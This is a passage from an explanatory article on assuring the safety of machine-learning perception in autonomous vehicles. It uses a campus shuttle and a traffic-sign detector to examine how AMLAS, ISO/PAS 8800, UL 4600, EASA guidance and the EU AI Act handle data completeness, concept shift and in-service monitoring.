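  - **Claim about the requirements:** data that meet the stated requirements make it possible to develop a safe enough model. A written justification supports this.
  - **Claim about the data:** the data meet those requirements. Separate results for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance support this.

An assessor should examine the claim about the requirements most closely. "Completeness" in AMLAS is close to what earlier sections called coverage, and it also misses concepts that nobody has listed. The only protection is in the earlier stages of AMLAS, which include an explicit assumption that the system's safety analysis has identified the right requirements for the model.

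Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that an open environment is particularly hard to describe completely, and that researchers are still working out how to assure that an ODD is complete. They also write that developers have to combine AMLAS with guidance on the whole system. One such guide is SACE, from the University of York.

After release, AMLAS calls for two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the model against its existing requirements while it runs. Offline monitoring looks for changes that might make those requirements unsuitable. For example, users of a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer found a hazard the designers had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues don't use the term "concept shift", but a new rule about e-scooters would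 belong under offline monitoring.

### A worked example with traffic signs

Vehicle makers can also follow ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a voluntary specification. It has clauses on assurance arguments, safety analysis of datasets, and measures during operation. The operational measures include re-evaluating the assurance argument periodically, and retraining, re-validating and re-approving the model.

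In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) applies the specification to a traffic-sign detector, as far as verification. The specification requires developers to look for faults in a dataset that could violate a safety requirement, find their causes and specify countermeasures. They must also trace each data requirement to a safety requirement, and tell the people responsible for the whole vehicle about any conditions in which the model falls short.

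| Property | Requirement | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent the vehicle's camera and contain only UK signs | A different camera of similar performance and equal resolution; German images with irrelevant signs removed |
| Accuracy | Each box drawn round a sign contains the whole sign | Trained annotators and random checks |
| Balance | Equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | Rare wildlife warnings merged into one class; surplus speed-limit signs left out |
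| Completeness | Every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | Synthetic images added because heavy rain was scarce |

An assessor could question several of these answers. For example, merging the wildlife signs improves the balance by removing distinctions from the concept set. That is harmless if the car should respond to every wildlife warning in the same way, but the evidence for this has to come from a hazard analysis rather than a count of images per class.

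Removing non-UK signs from the German images does not add the UK signs that Germany lacks. Some signs also look much the same in both countries but have different meanings. A German "50" limits drivers to 50 kilometres an hour (31 miles an hour), while a British "50" means 50 miles an hour. If the labels record only the number, the car can apply the right unit later. If they record the German speed, the data contain a concept shift between the two countries but could still appear to satisfy all four properties.

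The completeness requirement is also harder to meet than it looks. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations of values. With the original 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, but the collection has only about 52,000 images, a fifth of which are set aside for internal testing. Even if each of the remaining 41,600 images showed a different case, they would cover only 56% of the cases. Some combinations may be impossible, and synthetic images can cover others, so the developers should list the combinations they ruled out and report the share they covered with synthetic images.

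Even the safety requirements can be read in different ways. One requires the detector to find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. Suppose a car passes 1,000 stop signs, each within that distance for the same number of frames. The detector finds 950 in every frame and never finds the other 50, perhaps because they are faded or overgrown. It meets the requirement if the frames are pooled, but the car could drive through 50 junctions without stopping. Requiring detection in 95% of the frames for each sign would rule out this detector.

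Another requirement is that, where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that it should be right in more than 99% of those frames, but read literally it could allow a false detection in 98% of them. Paterson and colleagues state the requirement more clearly, as a false-detection probability below 1%.

These gaps show that a safety case can have an entry under every heading and still leave important questions unanswered. They don't show that the specification is unsound, because Hawkins presents a single pass through an example and expects real projects to repeat the stages. Hawkins is also an author of AMLAS, which uses almost the same example, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

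### Data that match but mean something else

The Safety Critical Systems Club sets three objectives that deal directly with concept mismatch. One of them, COM1-3, is that the "data captures the required algorithm behaviour". Because training data replace detailed requirements, developers have to argue that the data suit the particular task. Suggested ways to gather evidence include looking at typical and unusual examples, searching for rare subclasses and discussing the findings with domain experts.

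Its advice on traffic signs differs from the BSI example. The club suggests that training a detector for British signs on signs from continental Europe and elsewhere as well might make it more robust, whereas Hawkins requires UK signs only. Both approaches can be reasonable. Foreign signs can help a model handle more shapes, colours and weather, provided that developers convert every label to its British meaning. The UK-only rule avoids that work but provides less variety.

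COM1-4 requires protection against harm from distribution shift. The club defines distribution shift broadly enough to include a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs, so COM1-4 covers concept shift without using the term. The guidance warns that data can be statistically similar but have a different meaning. Its example is a set of values distributed symmetrically around zero, where reversing the sign of every value leaves the distribution unchanged.

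This could happen on the shuttle. Suppose a sensor measures how fast people are moving sideways, with positive values for movement to the right, and people on each side of the path are equally likely to walk either way. A technician then installs a replacement sensor back to front. Someone walking towards the shuttle's path now appears to be walking away from it, but the readings have the same distribution as before:

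P(x) = P(−x)

A monitor that compares only the old and new distributions can't detect the fault, no matter how many readings it collects. The shuttle could detect it within seconds by comparing each reading with the change in the person's position between camera frames. The assessor should therefore ask what each monitor compares, as well as how sensitive it is.

An alarm about a difference in data distribution is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the model has become less safe. Developers often add extra examples of rare, dangerous situations to the training data, so the data should differ from what the system encounters in operation. The club also cites cases in which a statistical difference between training and test data had no noticeable effect on performance.

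The third objective, ARC1-2, is about single inputs: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." The system has to recognise such an input and respond safely. The simplest method stores the highest and lowest value of each measurement in the training data and accepts any input within those limits. But the limits can enclose large empty regions. If the training examples fill a ball in a space of ten measurements, about 99.75% of the box that the limits define lies outside the ball, and the method would accept any input there.

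Some of the suggested responses would also be risky for a novel class. One is to replace an unfamiliar input with the closest familiar one. This could work for a slightly noisy sensor reading, but it might make the system treat a student on an electric unicycle as a pedestrian. Another suggestion is to declare the output invalid and rely on another part of the system, which is safer if that part doesn't need a label.

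These objectives come from the third version of the Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance, which is voluntary and which the club does not yet consider "proven through use". *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) has the same stated aim and scope, but the club still presents the third version on its *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* page. A safety case should state which version it follows, because the wording can change. For example, ARC1-2 referred to "training, test and verification data" until the club reworded it to include reinforcement learning.

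### Other standards and the law

UL 4600 is a voluntary safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Wagner and Carlan (2024) write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety cases have become best practice for these vehicles since the standard was published in 2020. The standard calls for indicators that show whether the claims in a safety case remain true in service, so a rise in the shuttle's audited error rate would be evidence against a specific claim.

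The aviation agency EASA has published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Under this guidance, developers have to define the model's operating conditions, show that the data are complete and representative for those conditions, and monitor the system in service. The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have drafted a related process standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

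The EU AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. It also requires developers to state what they assume the data measure, which could expose a proxy label such as health-care cost. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after release.

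These duties don't yet apply in full. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval law are largely exempt from the three articles, although future vehicle rules must take Articles 10 and 15 into account.

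| Framework | Status | Concept set | Coverage | Monitoring | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Voluntary | Assumes that the safety analysis found the right requirements | Listed features for every class | Online and offline | Not named; belongs under offline monitoring |
| Safety Critical Systems Club objectives | Voluntary | Data must capture the required behaviour | Search for rare cases and subclasses | Detect shifts and tolerate unfamiliar inputs | Included as a change between inputs and outputs |
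| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Complete and consistent safety requirements | Safety analysis of the dataset | Field data and periodic re-evaluation | Belongs under re-evaluation and re-approval |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Hazards in the operating environment | Evidence for each claim | Indicators tied to claims | Shows up when an indicator contradicts a claim |
| EASA guidance | Guidance for applicants | Defined operating conditions | Complete and representative data | Checks in service | Belongs under continuing safety assessment |
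| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties postponed | Stated assumptions about what data measure | Relevant, representative and complete data | Monitoring after release | Not named in Articles 10, 15 or 72 |

None of these frameworks guarantees that a team will find a missing concept. They differ mainly in where the oversight would show up. In AMLAS it would be a false assumption from the first stage, while under UL 4600 it might first appear as a worsening indicator.

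### A safety argument for the shuttle

Suppose the team has retrained the detector with a separate class for people on e-scooters and written a new safety case. Its main claim is that, within the ODD, wrong or missing labels will cause no more than one collision in ten years. The table gives the supporting argument, with illustrative numbers. The last column lists *defeaters*, observations that would undermine a claim or its evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* includes general templates for defeaters.

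| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept set includes every distinction the planner needs | Hazard analysis, attribute exploration and a Good-Turing estimate | The campus still resembles the sample | A near miss with an unlisted kind of thing, or many more new kinds than expected |
| The labels follow the current definitions | Annotator agreement on borderline cases; a record of each definition's version | Annotators know about every rule change | A batch labelled under an old rule |
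| The data cover each concept in the required conditions | Combinatorial coverage and a list of gaps | The recorded attributes are the ones that matter | Errors that share an unrecorded attribute, such as a delivery box |
| The detector misclassifies at most 2% of encounters | 42 errors in 3,000 independently labelled encounters; contrast pairs | The encounters represent the whole ODD | Six or more errors in a random audit of 131 |
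| The shuttle stays safe when a label is wrong or none fits | Track tests with unfamiliar objects; braking that doesn't depend on labels | The sensors can detect the object | One unfamiliar object for which the shuttle fails to slow down |
| The team notices changes and acts in time | Audit records; a named person who receives new university rules | Labels arrive within days | A missed audit, or a rule that took effect before the team heard of it |

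The limits in the last column have to be in place before the shuttle returns to service. Each defeater also needs an agreed response, such as slowing the shuttle or suspending the service while the team investigates.

### Where an assessor should press

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, describes three kinds of assertion in a safety argument that need their own support: those about the context, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Developers should give reasons to believe each assertion, identify the remaining doubts, and explain why those doubts are too small to matter.

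The list of concepts is the most important context for the shuttle. The assessor should ask to see which concepts the team rejected and why. If the list has no rejected entries, the team probably wrote down only what it already had in mind. The assessor can also talk to a groundskeeper who has never seen the list, because anything she mentions that isn't on it is evidence about how well the team searched.

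The 42 errors in 3,000 encounters give an error rate of 1.4%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.8%. That supports the 2% claim only if the team chose the encounters at random from the whole ODD and the annotators used the current definitions. The assessor can test the labels by relabelling 100 of the encounters from the written definitions alone and comparing the two sets of labels. The assessor should also match each test to the concern it addresses, as the catalogue *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* requires. The contrast pairs are the relevant evidence for the concern about reliance on the cycle lane.

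The reasoning needs the closest scrutiny. At 500 encounters a day, a 2% error rate produces ten misclassifications a day, or 36,500 in ten years. The main claim is true only if at most one of these ends in a collision, so almost all the protection must come from how the shuttle behaves when a label is wrong. The team would need about 110,000 independent trials with a wrong label and no collision to show by testing alone that fewer than one misclassification in 36,500 leads to a collision. It will therefore have to rely partly on an engineering argument about sensors and braking distances, and the assessor should check that argument more closely than the detector's accuracy.

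### Can such a case be convincing?

Paterson and colleagues write that AMLAS supports a "compelling safety case". Engineers already use safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear power, but Simon Burton and others have questioned how far confidence in them can extend to machine learning in complex environments. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* reports significant debate about whether anyone can make a convincing case for functions such as camera-based obstacle detection.

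Their doubts start with the semantic gap described earlier, which grows when the environment is unpredictable, when the system interacts with many people and machines, and when it takes over decisions that used to depend on human understanding. The paper uses a four-level scale to show why more data may not close the gap.

| Level | What is uncertain | Question about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random variation in the world | Will this pedestrian turn left or right? |
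| 2 | How strongly the evidence supports a probability | How far is the true error rate from 1.4%? |
| 3 | Whether the relevant evidence is complete | Do the 3,000 encounters represent December? |
| 4 | The structure of the system and its surroundings | Does the concept set include every distinction that matters? |

More test encounters reduce uncertainty at the second level, but the upper limit of 1.8% would be the same if all 3,000 encounters dated from July or if nobody had thought of e-scooters. At the fourth level, reliable numbers are not possible, and the paper calls the most severe uncertainty there "unmanageable" from the system's perspective. Methods that combine confidence in each part of an argument into one score have the same limitation, because people still have to supply the score for each part.

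One reply is that a safety case only has to give good grounds for believing that the remaining risk is acceptable, even if some uncertainty remains. This fairly describes safety cases in general, but it doesn't explain how to judge a risk nobody has identified. A Good-Turing estimate covers only how often such risks might appear.

Supporters can also point to monitoring, and the Fraunhofer paper also says that developers should keep refining the argument after release. Monitoring can shorten the time a false assumption goes unnoticed, but it can't protect the first person on an electric unicycle whom the shuttle meets.

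Researchers have applied AMLAS to a sepsis treatment adviser, a pedestrian emergency-braking system and a wildfire alert. These projects show that teams can build AMLAS cases and that the process brings clinicians, developers and safety engineers together. They don't establish that systems with an AMLAS case have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method and list as open questions how to set precise safety metrics, how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds and how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

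The most persuasive reply is to make the system's safety depend less on recognising objects. Burton and colleagues themselves built what the Fraunhofer paper calls a convincing case for a simple machine-learning function, using properties of the model and its environment that they could determine with high certainty. Braking for any solid object can be similarly simple, at least at low speed. If the shuttle travels at 15 kilometres an hour, reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it stops in about 5 metres and 1.9 seconds. A rider at 20 kilometres an hour covers 10.5 metres in that time. The shuttle therefore has to detect the rider at that distance and measure the rider's speed, but it doesn't need to identify what the rider is on.

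At 50 kilometres an hour, the same vehicle needs about 39 metres and 5.1 seconds to stop, and the rider covers more than 28 metres in that time. Measured speed is a poor guide to where someone will be five seconds later, so the vehicle has to predict what the person is likely to do, which depends much more on having the right category. An assessor could reasonably accept the shuttle's case at 15 kilometres an hour and reject the same evidence for a city taxi.
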